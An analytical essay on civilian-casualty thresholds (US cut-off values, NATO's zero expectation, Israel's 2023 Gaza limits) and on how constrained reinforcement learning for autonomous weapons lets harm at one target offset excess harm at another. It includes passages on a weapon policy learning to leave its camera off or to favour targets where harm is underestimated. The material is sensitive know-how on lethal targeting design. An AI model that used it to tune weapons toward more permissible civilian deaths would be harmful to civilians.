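Even when it is clear which strikes belong to one attack, a machine comparing harm with advantage needs a threshold. The earlier examples used an invented rate of 2 points per death. Armed forces have set real numbers, but most are limits on how many civilian deaths an officer may risk in one strike without asking a superior. Researchers have also asked experts how many deaths they would accept, and the experts disagreed.

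### The American cut-off value

US forces called their limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* defines it as the number of civilian casualties an operation can cause without approval from senior military leaders. If planners expected a strike to kill more, the strike commander had to ask someone higher up, who could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

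Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer, told Defense Daily that the idea of preset limits on civilian harm goes back to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car with four people around him. Gersten believed they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer thought they were civilians and stopped the strike, and Omar escaped. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to settle the numbers in advance. A general with a limit of six could then strike with four civilians present, without arguing with the lawyers.

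The limit was 30 in the 2003 Iraq war. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

Even with a value of zero, some strikes could put civilians at risk. Gersten remembers waking Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15, and says Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". Commanders then relied on their own judgement of proportionality.

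The official procedure also separates the casualty estimate from the legal judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) lists five questions to answer before any attack. Is the target positively identified? Are civilians within range of the weapon? Would another weapon or method reduce the harm? If not, how many civilians will the attack kill or injure? The legal judgement comes only in the fifth question, which is whether that harm is excessive and whether someone higher up must decide.

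Analysts estimate casualties by multiplying the affected area by the population density and a casualty factor, according to the Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009). If a strike affects 2,000 square metres with 10 people per 1,000 square metres, and the factor is 0.25, the estimate is 5 casualties. Targets expected to exceed preset thresholds went to the president or the defense secretary.

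The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018, telling Defense Daily that it had not found the value "effective or useful". Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, thinks a low value makes commanders consider the people on the ground, and says there is strong evidence that it reduces civilian harm. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon in 2003, sees little point in limiting estimated deaths when nobody checks the estimates against the actual deaths.

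### Zero expected deaths in Libya and Afghanistan

NATO went further in Libya in 2011. The Aviationist (2012) reports that the alliance told a United Nations inquiry it had a standard of "zero expectation" of death or injury to civilians. The ICRC's *Limiting the choice of weapons to protect civilians in an urban environment* lists this among the measures NATO adopted to minimize civilian harm. In Afghanistan, General David Petraeus's August 2010 tactical directive required commanders to determine that no civilians were present before approving a strike, with exceptions related to the safety of coalition and Afghan troops.

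NATO's strikes in Libya killed civilians even though it expected no deaths. Human Rights Watch (2012) investigated eight strikes on homes that killed 72 civilians, 24 of them children. NATO flew roughly 9,700 strike sorties in that campaign, so these deaths amount to about 0.007 per sortie. They would have fallen within a limit of 0.01 deaths per sortie, even though the eight strikes killed an average of nine civilians each.

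The ICRC's *Libya, NATO Intervention 2011* reproduces an account of a strike on a family home in Tripoli. Survivors told Amnesty International that 18 people were asleep inside. Five died and eight were injured. According to the account, knowing that several civilians are in a house should rule out attacking a combatant there, because the attack would probably be disproportionate.

### Israel's orders after 7 October 2023

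Israel's limits during the war in Gaza were much higher. Kingsley (2024) describes them in a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most anonymously, and verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

The Israeli military had four levels of risk, which allowed up to 0, 5, 10 or 20 civilian deaths per strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. The limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on Israel began, the military leadership made 20 the standard limit. Mid-ranking officers could now risk up to 20 civilian lives to strike a low-ranking fighter at home with his family. To target a few Hamas leaders,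 senior commanders approved strikes that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians.

The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed, but said its forces had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, fighters hiding among civilians and Hamas's tunnels. It argued that these conditions affect how the law applies, including which precautions are feasible.

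The Israeli military later tightened its rules. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. But mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 or fewer, so the rules remained far more permissive than before the war.

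### A daily limit of 500

On the evening of 8 October, a second order allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. If $h_i$ is the number of civilians that strike i endangers, the standard limits on that day were

$$h_i \le 20 \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i} h_i \le 500.$$

Twenty-five strikes that each endangered 20 people would have reached the order's total limit of 500. But if the first 24 strikes endangered nobody, the 25th could still endanger only 20, whereas a harm budget would have let it endanger up to 500. As written, then, the order added a cumulative limit to the limit on each strike, much as Lubell and Cohen propose for a whole war.

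For strikes below the individual limit, though, restraint earlier in the day could still make room for harm later. If earlier strikes had endangered 490 people, an officer who wanted to approve one that endangered 15 would have had to wait until the next day. If they had endangered only 300, the strike could have gone ahead at once. This isn't a problem if the strike was proportionate anyway, because the daily limit would only have delayed it. But an officer might have treated the unused part of the limit as a reason to approve an excessive strike.

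Israeli officials told the newspaper that the daily limit was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might mistake it for a quota they had to reach. Such a quota would be worse than a harm budget, which does not reward harm. Five officers reported pressure to propose a certain number of targets each day, but that quota was for targets, not civilians. The military removed the daily limit after two days, so there is little evidence of how officers understood it. The limit of 20 remained, and officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

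The numbers also refer to people endangered, not expected deaths. If each person endangered had a 40% chance of dying, endangering 500 people would mean 200 expected deaths. Someone who copied the Israeli figure into a harm budget would have to decide whether it meant people endangered or expected deaths.

### Why the caps say little about the law

Under the same proportionality rule, the usual limit on civilian casualties in an attack on a low-ranking enemy was zero for US forces during much of the Obama administration, 20 for Israeli forces in October 2023, and 10 for Israeli forces a month later.

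A low cap reflects a government's policy, which may be stricter than the law. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, Savage quotes the US Defense Department as saying that its standards for reducing civilian harm are often much more restrictive than the law of war requires. David Deptula, a retired air force general, told Defense Daily that a limit of zero "far exceeds" international law. Since custom becomes law only if states regard it as binding, a cap that a state presents as voluntary is poor evidence of a legal threshold. A high cap is also poor evidence, because it shows only what one army was prepared to authorize, and other states may consider that unlawful.

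A flat cap is also the same whatever the target is worth. The eight deaths at strike D would fall under a cap of 20 whether D destroyed an air-defence radar or an empty truck. Even when a strike was within the cap, Israeli officers had to conclude that the harm was proportionate to the target's military value. An autonomous weapon with only the cap would not make that judgement.

Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects the criticism that the American cut-off value was a war crime, arguing that it does not satisfy the mental element required by the Rome Statute. This argument concerns only criminal guilt, so a strike within the cut-off could still have broken the Protocol's rule.

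### Experts who understood the rule but disagreed on the number

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people apply the rule reliably. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialized in law or the ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

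The researchers looked for three things. Reliable judges should give similar answers, respond to the factors that matter, and resist bias. Academics and officers did well on the second test and understood the principle in the abstract, unlike the lay participants. But neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreeing on the answers. The institute also reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, and that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. (Israel's own limits rose sharply three years later, so answers to a hypothetical case may not predict what an army will authorize after an attack.)

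Experts can understand the same rule and still disagree widely about how many deaths to accept. Suppose an expert accepts up to $h = ka$ deaths for an advantage a, where k is the number of deaths allowed per point of advantage. One expert might accept 3 deaths in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another accepts 30 and 60. Both recognize that the second target is worth twice as much as the first, but their limits differ by a factor of ten. The difference could come from k or from how highly each expert values the targets, and it is impossible to tell which from their answers alone.

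Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, asked in almost the same terms what coefficient converts military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties, and answered that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". The team had hoped experts would help find it.

Gillard replied to sceptics that commanders make these judgements constantly. The study is consistent with this, but suggests that the result depends a good deal on who is judging. Real decisions may be more consistent than survey answers, because officers can consult lawyers and colleagues, or less consistent, because officers are under pressure and want the attack to succeed.

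*In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article about the findings, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the institute, would put more emphasis on the process before an attack and on investigating the harm afterwards. This is sensible advice for an army, but it does not give the designer of an autonomous weapon a number to use.

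### Letting software estimate the harm

Zając (2023) proposes a way for autonomous weapons to comply with the proportionality rule while people make part of the judgement. He is writing about ethics but uses the rule's legal wording. He divides the assessment into estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Software could estimate the harm, which he describes as physics rather than ethics. People would do the other two in advance.

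Many attacks at sea or in the air would need no such assessment, because no civilians are nearby. For an important target on land, a commander would set a limit on acceptable harm, and the weapon would strike only if its estimate of the harm stayed within that limit. The limit would need an expiry time, because a target's importance can change. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its importance within an hour.

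Zając's more controversial suggestion is for targets that the weapon finds by itself, such as tanks or artillery. Commanders would give each class of target a "price tag", the number of civilian lives they would accept losing to destroy one. The tag would apply only in one sector, and commanders would review it every few days. It would be based only on the advantage that destroying a tank nearly always brings, not on any further advantage from the local situation. The tag would therefore be lower than the number of civilian deaths a soldier might accept on seeing that the tank was blocking a major offensive.

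Critics object that nobody can set such values in advance. Zając discusses Markus Wagner's argument that the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment can't be determined beforehand. Zając accepts this for a whole war but not for the next few hours, since artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to reach their targets. Louise Doswald-Beck doubts that anyone can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając replies that rough limits can be set even without exact numbers. He argues that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is excessive in nearly any scenario, while killing one usually is not.

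The tags could sometimes be wrong. A weapon might strike an abandoned tank, or one whose crew was about to surrender, and cause harm for almost no military gain. Zając answers that soldiers make such mistakes too, and that commanders would have to allow for how often the weapon makes them.

His confidence in software estimates is harder to defend. Physics is enough to calculate a blast, but the number of deaths also depends on where people are. According to the Joint Staff's briefing, the American method leaves out weapon malfunctions, delivery errors and unknown people passing through. Israeli officers often estimated how many people remained in a building from mobile phone use in the surrounding area. On 16 November 2023, a strike hit a house in Gaza City where 52 people were sheltering, and surviving relatives counted at least 42 dead. Kingsley reports that the phone-based formula would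 have given an estimate of only a handful of civilians, because most of the neighbourhood had left. A weapon with a limit of five expected civilian deaths could have made the same strike and recorded it as acceptable.

Better sensors might reduce these errors. Zając suspects that a pilot might adjust an estimate out of a desire for the strike to go ahead, which software would not do. But a designer would have to compare the estimates with actual deaths, which Garlasco says the Pentagon has not done and Israeli officers say their military rarely attempted.

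### Could one fixed price match "excessive"?

A single price can reproduce any set of price tags if the designer chooses the reward points to fit. A weapon that strikes whenever r − λc is at least zero will strike with up to r/λ expected deaths, so r/λ is the target's price tag. If λ is fixed at 2 and commanders would accept 3 deaths for a tank and 1 for a supply truck, the tank should earn 6 points and the truck 2. The legal judgement is then made when setting the points, not the price. If the designer chose the points for another reason, such as making training run smoothly, nobody would have judged the resulting tags acceptable. The points would also have to change with the military situation, as Zając's tags do.

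There is still no agreed number of civilian deaths to set as the price of a target. For a tank, Zając's rough limits leave a range from one death to 100. He cites a stricter standard from the legal philosopher Adil Haque, who argues that soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. A designer who followed Haque would set each price near the bottom of its range, so the weapon would obey the proportionality rule but pass up many strikes that the law allows. If the harm estimates were good, a fixed price could therefore serve as a cautious limit on each attack without settling where "excessive" begins.

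The multiplier that training finds under a harm budget cannot do this, because it depends on how much of the budget the harm at other targets uses up. If it falls from 2 to 1, the tank's tag rises from 3 deaths to 6 and the truck's from 1 to 2. A commander might have a good reason to change a tag, for example if the enemy has few tanks left and each one matters more, but fewer deaths at other targets would not be a good reason.

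## Can training be set up so that harm cannot be carried over?

A designer can rule out offsetting by making the training limit count only the harm in each attack beyond what the law would accept. A harmless attack then contributes zero, whereas under a limit on all harm, low harm in one attack would leave room for more in another. The designer would need a legal ceiling for every attack. Experts disagree widely about where those ceilings lie, but the method works the same way wherever they are.

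### Averaging only the excess

Let h be the harm expected from an attack when the weapon decides to launch it, and let t be the most harm that would not be excessive for that attack. The designer could limit the average over all attacks in either of these ways:

$$\mathbb{E}[h-t]\le 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,h-t)]\le 0.$$

The limit on the left permits offsetting, because every attack with h below t adds a negative number that can cancel an excess elsewhere. The limit on the right prevents this because none of its terms can be negative, and non-negative numbers average zero only if all of them are zero. Every attack the weapon makes in training therefore has to satisfy h ≤ t by itself.

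The table applies both limits to the four strikes from the earlier example, counting each as a separate attack. Under the illustrative test of 2 points per death, t is half of each strike's advantage.

| Strike | Expected deaths, h | Ceiling, t | h − t | max(0, h − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 19.5 | −5.5 | 4 |

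The total of h − t is negative, so the limit on the left permits all four strikes. D exceeds its ceiling by four deaths, but A is far enough below its ceiling to offset that by itself. The limit on the right rules out D and permits A, B and C. Precautions that cut the deaths at B and C to zero would create more slack under the left limit but make no difference under the right one.

The simulator has to work out the expected harm before it subtracts the ceiling and replaces any negative result with zero (clips it). Suppose a strike with a ceiling of 5 has a 10% chance of killing ten people and otherwise harms nobody. Its expected harm is 1, well below the ceiling. If the simulator instead subtracted the ceiling from the actual deaths and clipped each result, one strike in ten would have an excess of 5 and the average excess would be 0.5. A limit of zero on that average would ban the strike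 even though it passes the test. To estimate h, the designer could simulate the same strike many times from the same information and average the deaths.

Clipping can also train the weapon to leave its camera off. Suppose a house is equally likely to contain no civilians or eight, all of whom would die in a strike, and the target inside is worth 8 points, so the ceiling is 4 expected deaths. With the camera off, the expected number of deaths is 4, so the weapon may strike and earns 8 points every time. With the camera on, it strikes only when there are no civilians and earns 4 points on average. Leaving the camera off brings no legal advantage, because the law requires feasible precautions and takes account of what the attacker could reasonably have found out. The designer should therefore calculate h as if the weapon had used the camera.

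### Where to clip

Yuan and Lamperski (2018) used clipping for systems that make a long series of decisions, in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*. They pointed out that earlier methods limited the sum of violations, so decisions well within the limit could cancel out decisions that broke it. They clipped each violation at zero and squared it, which prevents cancellation and penalises large violations most heavily. Peng and colleagues found that a chatbot's safe responses could offset unsafe ones, and similarly penalised the violation for each prompt.

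Research on constrained reinforcement learning often clips somewhere else. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, distinguish "soft" from "hard" violation over K episodes of training. For a cost with limit d, the two measures are

$$\text{soft}=\max\Big(0,\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C^{(k)}-d\big)\Big),\qquad \text{hard}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\,J_C^{(k)}-d\big),$$

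where $J_C^{(k)}$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode k. If two policies have expected costs of 30 and 20 and the limit is 25, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 5.

Most guarantees for multiplier methods concern the soft measure. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, consider this unsafe in practice because an algorithm could score well while swinging between reckless and overcautious policies. They designed a multiplier method whose hard violation grows only roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. If the total were at most 100 over 10,000 episodes, at most 100 episodes could exceed the limit by 1 or more. Their method needs a policy known to stay under the limit, which for a weapon could be holding fire. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained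 MDPs* (2024) reports simulations of a small problem (five states and five actions) in which the hard violation of ordinary multiplier methods could keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes. Cancellation thus happens in actual training runs, at least when reward and safety conflict.

Even a hard violation of zero would not stop the offsetting between B and D, because each $J_C^{(k)}$ is already an average over everything that one policy might do, and the clip is applied only after that averaging. The policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten has an average cost of 10, which is under a limit of 25, so both measures are zero. Clipping each episode separately gives an excess of 75 in one episode out of ten, or 7.5 on average. If an episode is a patrol with forty engagements, the designer has to clip each attack separately to catch a single excessive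 strike on an otherwise harmless patrol.

The unit should still be the attack, not the individual shot. Destroying only one of the three anti-aircraft sites in the earlier example fails the test, while destroying all three passes. If the strikes legally form one attack, h and t have to cover all of them together.

### A price that only rises

With the clipped limit, the usual update of the multiplier becomes

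$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,h-t)].$$

The added term is never negative, so the price never falls. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses an update of this kind. A batch of harmless engagements leaves the price unchanged, which prevents carry-over. But a batch that goes wrong early in training, perhaps because harm was poorly estimated, raises the price permanently.

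A high price causes fewer problems with the clipped limit than with a harm budget. Under a budget, strike C, with 9 points and 3 expected deaths, scores 9 − 3λ, so the weapon stops choosing it once the price λ passes 3. With the clipped limit, C scores 9 at any price because its expected deaths are within the limit. Problems arise mainly near the limit, where a small estimation error can give an acceptable strike a huge penalty.

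The mathematical guarantee of a finite price lapses, however. Zhou and colleagues give the standard bound. If some policy $\bar\pi$ stays under the limit by an amount θ, then

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\bar\pi)}{\theta}.$$

If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the price is at most 10 when the slack θ is 0.1 and at most 100 when θ is 0.01. Under a harm budget, a weapon that never fires has slack equal to the whole budget. But the clipped excess cannot go below zero, so no policy has any slack and the bound disappears. An earlier algorithm could keep its total violation below a fixed number however long it ran, provided that some choice stayed strictly under the limit. Yi and colleagues could not prove the same for their clipped version, because clipped constraints never meet that condition.

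Without the guarantee, a finite price may still exist. D scores 8 − 4λ, so any λ above 2 deters it. But a strike worth 8 points with 4.01 expected deaths exceeds the ceiling by only 0.01, so deterring it takes a λ above 800. With 4.0001 expected deaths, it takes a λ above 80,000. No finite price deters every strike slightly over the ceiling, because each one still earns the target's full value while the penalty shrinks with the excess.

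One remedy is to impose a fixed penalty for any excess, however small. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) sets the cost at zero when a state satisfies the safety rule and above zero otherwise, so an episode's total cost is zero if and only if nothing in it broke the rule. If each excessive attack adds 1 to the cost, a multiplier larger than the most reward such an attack could bring is enough to deter it. A fixed penalty alone would treat one excess death like a hundred, so it would not steer a policy that has not yet met the limit toward a smaller excess. The designer could avoid this by adding a second penalty that grows with the excess.

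In practice, training rarely brings the average excess to exactly zero, so designers usually allow some tolerance, and any tolerance on an average permits a little offsetting. If the average excess may be 0.01, the weapon can make a strike like D, with an excess of 4, once in 400 attacks. Adding harmless attacks to the simulator then allows more strikes like D among the others.

Clipping does not have to hurt performance much, at least in simple problems. Yi and colleagues simulated 5,000 successive decisions, each a choice of two numbers under three constraints, and repeated this 1,000 times. Their two clipped algorithms had slightly smaller total violations than the best of four earlier methods, and lower losses than all four. In these problems, any blend of two acceptable choices is also acceptable, which is not true of decisions to strike or hold fire.

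### A separate price for each situation

A single multiplier on the summed excess treats every situation alike. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this usually makes a policy too cautious in safe places and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones. The paper instead gives each state s its own multiplier λ(s). There are too many possible camera images and positions to list a multiplier for each, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier.

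Let F(s) be the number of future violations expected from state s onwards, with later ones discounted. For a weapon, a violation would be an attack with h above t. After each round, the method calculates a target for every sampled state,

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}(s)=\max\big(0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\big),$$

where ρ is a positive penalty factor, and trains the network to reproduce these targets. The harm at B does not appear in the target for D's state, so restraint at B does not make D cheaper.

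The network can weaken this separation. Zhang and colleagues explain that raising the penalty in one state also tends to raise it in similar states, including safe ones near a hazard. And if the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, later training may erase the penalty the network had learned there. A weapon that finished its training over empty desert could lose some of the penalty it had learned for markets, even though the method never adds up harm across the two settings.

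Their remedy combines the targets above with an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, before the multiplier catches up. They tested it on eight simulated tasks with robots that drive, swim or run, training each policy five times. The method balanced reward and safety better than seven other algorithms, with smaller swings during training. The multipliers also reflected local danger. As a robot sped up, the penalty rose around each obstacle because the robot needed more distance to brake.

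The results do not guarantee that no violation will occur. The convergence proof assumes that a blend of two policies never has lower reward or higher cost than the same blend of their separate results. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is hard to establish in their setting. In the experiments, they also relaxed the limit on F(s) from 0 to 0.1 to keep policies from becoming too cautious. This tolerance applies to each state separately, so unused tolerance in one state does not formally carry over to another.

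### Limits on the worst cases

Another approach limits harm in the tail, meaning the worst episodes, instead of the average over all episodes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR). With the tail set at 10%, CVaR is the average harm in the worst tenth of episodes, so low harm in the other nine-tenths cannot offset it.

Harmless engagements can still offset deadly ones inside the tail, though. Suppose each episode is a single engagement, the worst tenth may average at most 4 deaths, and one engagement in twenty offers strike D while the others harm nobody. If the weapon makes D every time, the worst tenth is half D strikes and half harmless engagements, which average exactly 4 deaths. If one engagement in ten offered D, the weapon could make it only half the time within the limit. The mix of scenarios therefore still determines how often the weapon makes D.

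High harm is also different from excessive harm, so a tail limit could block a lawful strike and allow an unlawful one. A strike expected to kill 15 people at a headquarters would fall in the tail even if the headquarters was important enough to justify 20 deaths. A strike expected to kill one person beside an empty truck might be excessive but would stay out of the tail. Applying the limit to the tail of h − t would correct this, but attacks within the worst tenth could still offset one another. Only a limit on the single worst attack would prevent that, and it amounts to requiring h ≤ t for every attack.

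Tail limits also have a technical drawback. Kushwaha and colleagues note that these limits often lack the linear structure of limits on expected cost, so they need specialised algorithms.

### Budgets that the weapon can read

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a limit on the total cost of each run, with no averaging across runs. If each run were a weapon's patrol, a harmless patrol could not offset a harmful one. But the limit would apply to the patrol's total, so restraint at B would still allow more harm at D.

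A limit on each step sounds stricter, but it can be the same budget in another form. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a policy keeps its total cost within d exactly if the cost of each step stays within the budget remaining at that step. The remaining budget starts at $b_0=d$ and then follows

$$b_{k+1}=\frac{b_k-c_k}{\gamma},$$

where $c_k$ is the cost of step k and γ is the discount factor. A designer could truthfully report that the weapon checks every strike against a limit, although that limit depends entirely on how much harm the weapon has already caused.

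Dividing by γ also makes unused budget grow, because discounting makes later harm count for less. If γ is 0.99, a weapon that starts with a budget of 10 deaths and harms nobody for 70 steps may then kill about 20 people. Setting γ to 1 stops the growth, but unused budget still carries over.

Sauté RL includes the remaining budget in the state. This makes the carry-over explicit, so an inspector can at least see how much budget is left and test how the weapon responds to it.

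### Checking each attack before release

The most direct way to prevent carry-over is to leave the rule out of the reward and have a separate program enforce it, by comparing h with t before each attack and blocking the attack if h is larger. The program needs no multiplier and no record of earlier harm, so its decision does not depend on what happened at B. It would block D even if the policy had learned to offset.

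Kushwaha and colleagues describe similar devices in robotics. One is a safety layer, which replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one, such as a smaller force on a joint. In a weapon, the replacement might be a smaller warhead, a later time or no strike at all. They also mention an alternative used in training, where any violation ends the episode in a failure state with a heavy penalty. The penalty has to be heavy because ending the episode takes no future reward away from a weapon that is already at the last target of its patrol.

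The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a check of this kind for weapons, called an ethical governor. It sits between the system that chooses actions and the weapon, and it withholds permission to fire if a prohibition applies. It also searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that keeps civilian harm acceptable given the target's importance. Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers later described the structure of a hypothetical targeting system that would apply the legal tests, including proportionality, as part of its decision.

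A check on each attack can work alongside a harm budget. With a budget of 10 deaths, the weapon makes strikes A, B and C but never D, both before and after the precautions. The budget still caps the total if conditions change. Together, the check and the budget meet the two conditions in Lubell and Cohen's proposal, a ceiling for each attack and a limit on the sum. The budget could still block an acceptable strike because of harm elsewhere, but it could no longer help to permit an excessive one.

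The check relies on estimates of harm, and training can make errors in those estimates matter more. Suppose the check underestimates harm in one kind of building, so that it passes strikes there that should fail. If the designer trains the policy with the check in place, strikes on those buildings earn reward while similar strikes elsewhere do not, and the policy will learn to prefer them. An error that affects one in fifty strikes on randomly chosen targets could affect a much larger share of strikes on the targets that the policy selects. Testers should therefore measure the errors on the strikes that the trained weapon proposes.

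A check also does not answer the ICRC's objection to delegating the legal judgement to a machine. A program that applies a ceiling set by a commander for a particular target comes closer to answering it than one that calculates the ceiling, t, itself.

### How well stricter limits work on simulated robots

Tetteh and Fleming tested several versions of tail limits and remaining budgets on simulated robots, with a budget of 25 for each episode of up to 1,000 steps. They called a policy tail-safe if its worst tenth of episodes averaged 25 or less.

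The experiments began with five standard algorithms that limit only the average cost. The robots had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and each trained policy ran for 100 test episodes.

| Algorithm | Task | Return | Average cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lag | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
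| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lag | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lag | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| SAC-Lag | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The worst tenth had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. (The highest figure comes from a single training run, the others from two to four.) But only CPO kept its average cost within the budget, so most of these policies were unsafe by either measure. A later test on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box, gave clearer examples of high tail costs that the average doesn't show. Two methods had average costs of 20 and 8, but costs of 204 and 76 in their worst tenths.

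Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs. In 13 runs, feasibility gating predicted whether the robot could still stay safe. If it could, the robot pursued reward; otherwise, it concentrated on reducing violations. In four runs, the policy was given its remaining budget. In 12 runs, a single multiplier was adjusted in response to the tail of recent episodes. The other nine runs predicted a range of possible future costs for each state and action and penalised the upper end.

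None of them worked. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the worst tenth was between 200 and 420 under both kinds of tail-based constraint tested. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that no penalty can separate useful from dangerous movement, but their experiments do not establish this.

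Results were much better on tasks in which a robot runs or walks under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, which combines tail penalties with more adventurous exploration, was tail-safe in every run on three of these four tasks and in four of five runs on the other. It failed on all four navigation tasks. Neither feature was essential on two of the speed-limit tasks, where versions without one or the other were also safe. So were some ordinary multiplier methods trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, although Tetteh and Fleming tried each of those budgets only once. Lowering the budget also lowered return in one case. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a multiplier method with a budget of 10 earned 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC.

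The difference seems to depend on whether a policy can often be safe and successful in the same episode. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget and half had a return above 2,900. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high return. When Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, the cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 with one hazard to 177 with eight, while return stayed near 27. With two hazards, however, 94% of episodes were safe, but the worst tenth still had a cost of 116, with a return below zero. They ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of this.

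These experiments are weak evidence about weapons, whether the robots succeeded or failed. A moving robot's momentum can carry it into a hazard it is trying to avoid. A weapon causes most of its incidental harm when it releases force, and it can usually hold fire until then, so a check before release is more promising for a weapon than for a robot in a crowded room. The robots' successes do not transfer easily either, because a robot can measure its own speed exactly, while a weapon has to estimate how many people are inside a building.

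The robots' budget was also the same in every episode, whereas the legal ceiling changes with the target. A cost of 100 is always four times the robot's budget, but no one can judge whether 100 expected deaths are proportionate until someone has assessed the military advantage. A better experiment would give each simulated target its own value of t and measure h − t for each attack. It also wouldn't automatically count low reward as a failure of training, because a weapon that obeyed the rule should earn little if most valuable targets stood among homes.

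### Testing for carry-over

An inspector can test whether a finished weapon offsets one attack against another by presenting the same strike, D, after different histories. The weapon is given D after three harmless engagements and again after three harmful ones, with identical sensor data at D each time. If it strikes more often after the harmless ones, it probably tracks accumulated harm, through either a remaining budget or a multiplier that continues to change in the field.

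The histories must differ only in civilian harm. If the harmful engagements also used up ammunition or alerted the enemy, the weapon might hold fire for legitimate reasons. The inspector should also repeat each history, because the policy may be partly random. D should be tried at several points in the patrol, because a remaining budget has the most influence near the end.

This test cannot detect a trade that took place during training, because a frozen policy with no record of past harm treats D the same way whatever happened before. To expose one, the inspector has to retrain the weapon with a different mix of scenarios. In the earlier example, a weapon retrained with the precautions at B and C would make D every time instead of half the time. A weapon trained with the clipped limit would never make D, with or without those precautions.

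Retraining also needs controls. The new mix should contain as many examples of D as the old one, so that the weapon has the same opportunity to learn about it, and only the harm at other targets should change. The inspector would need several runs with each mix, because two training runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different policies. Comparing the final multipliers also helps, because if λ falls when B and C become harmless, the penalty for D has fallen too, even if the weapon does not yet strike D more often.

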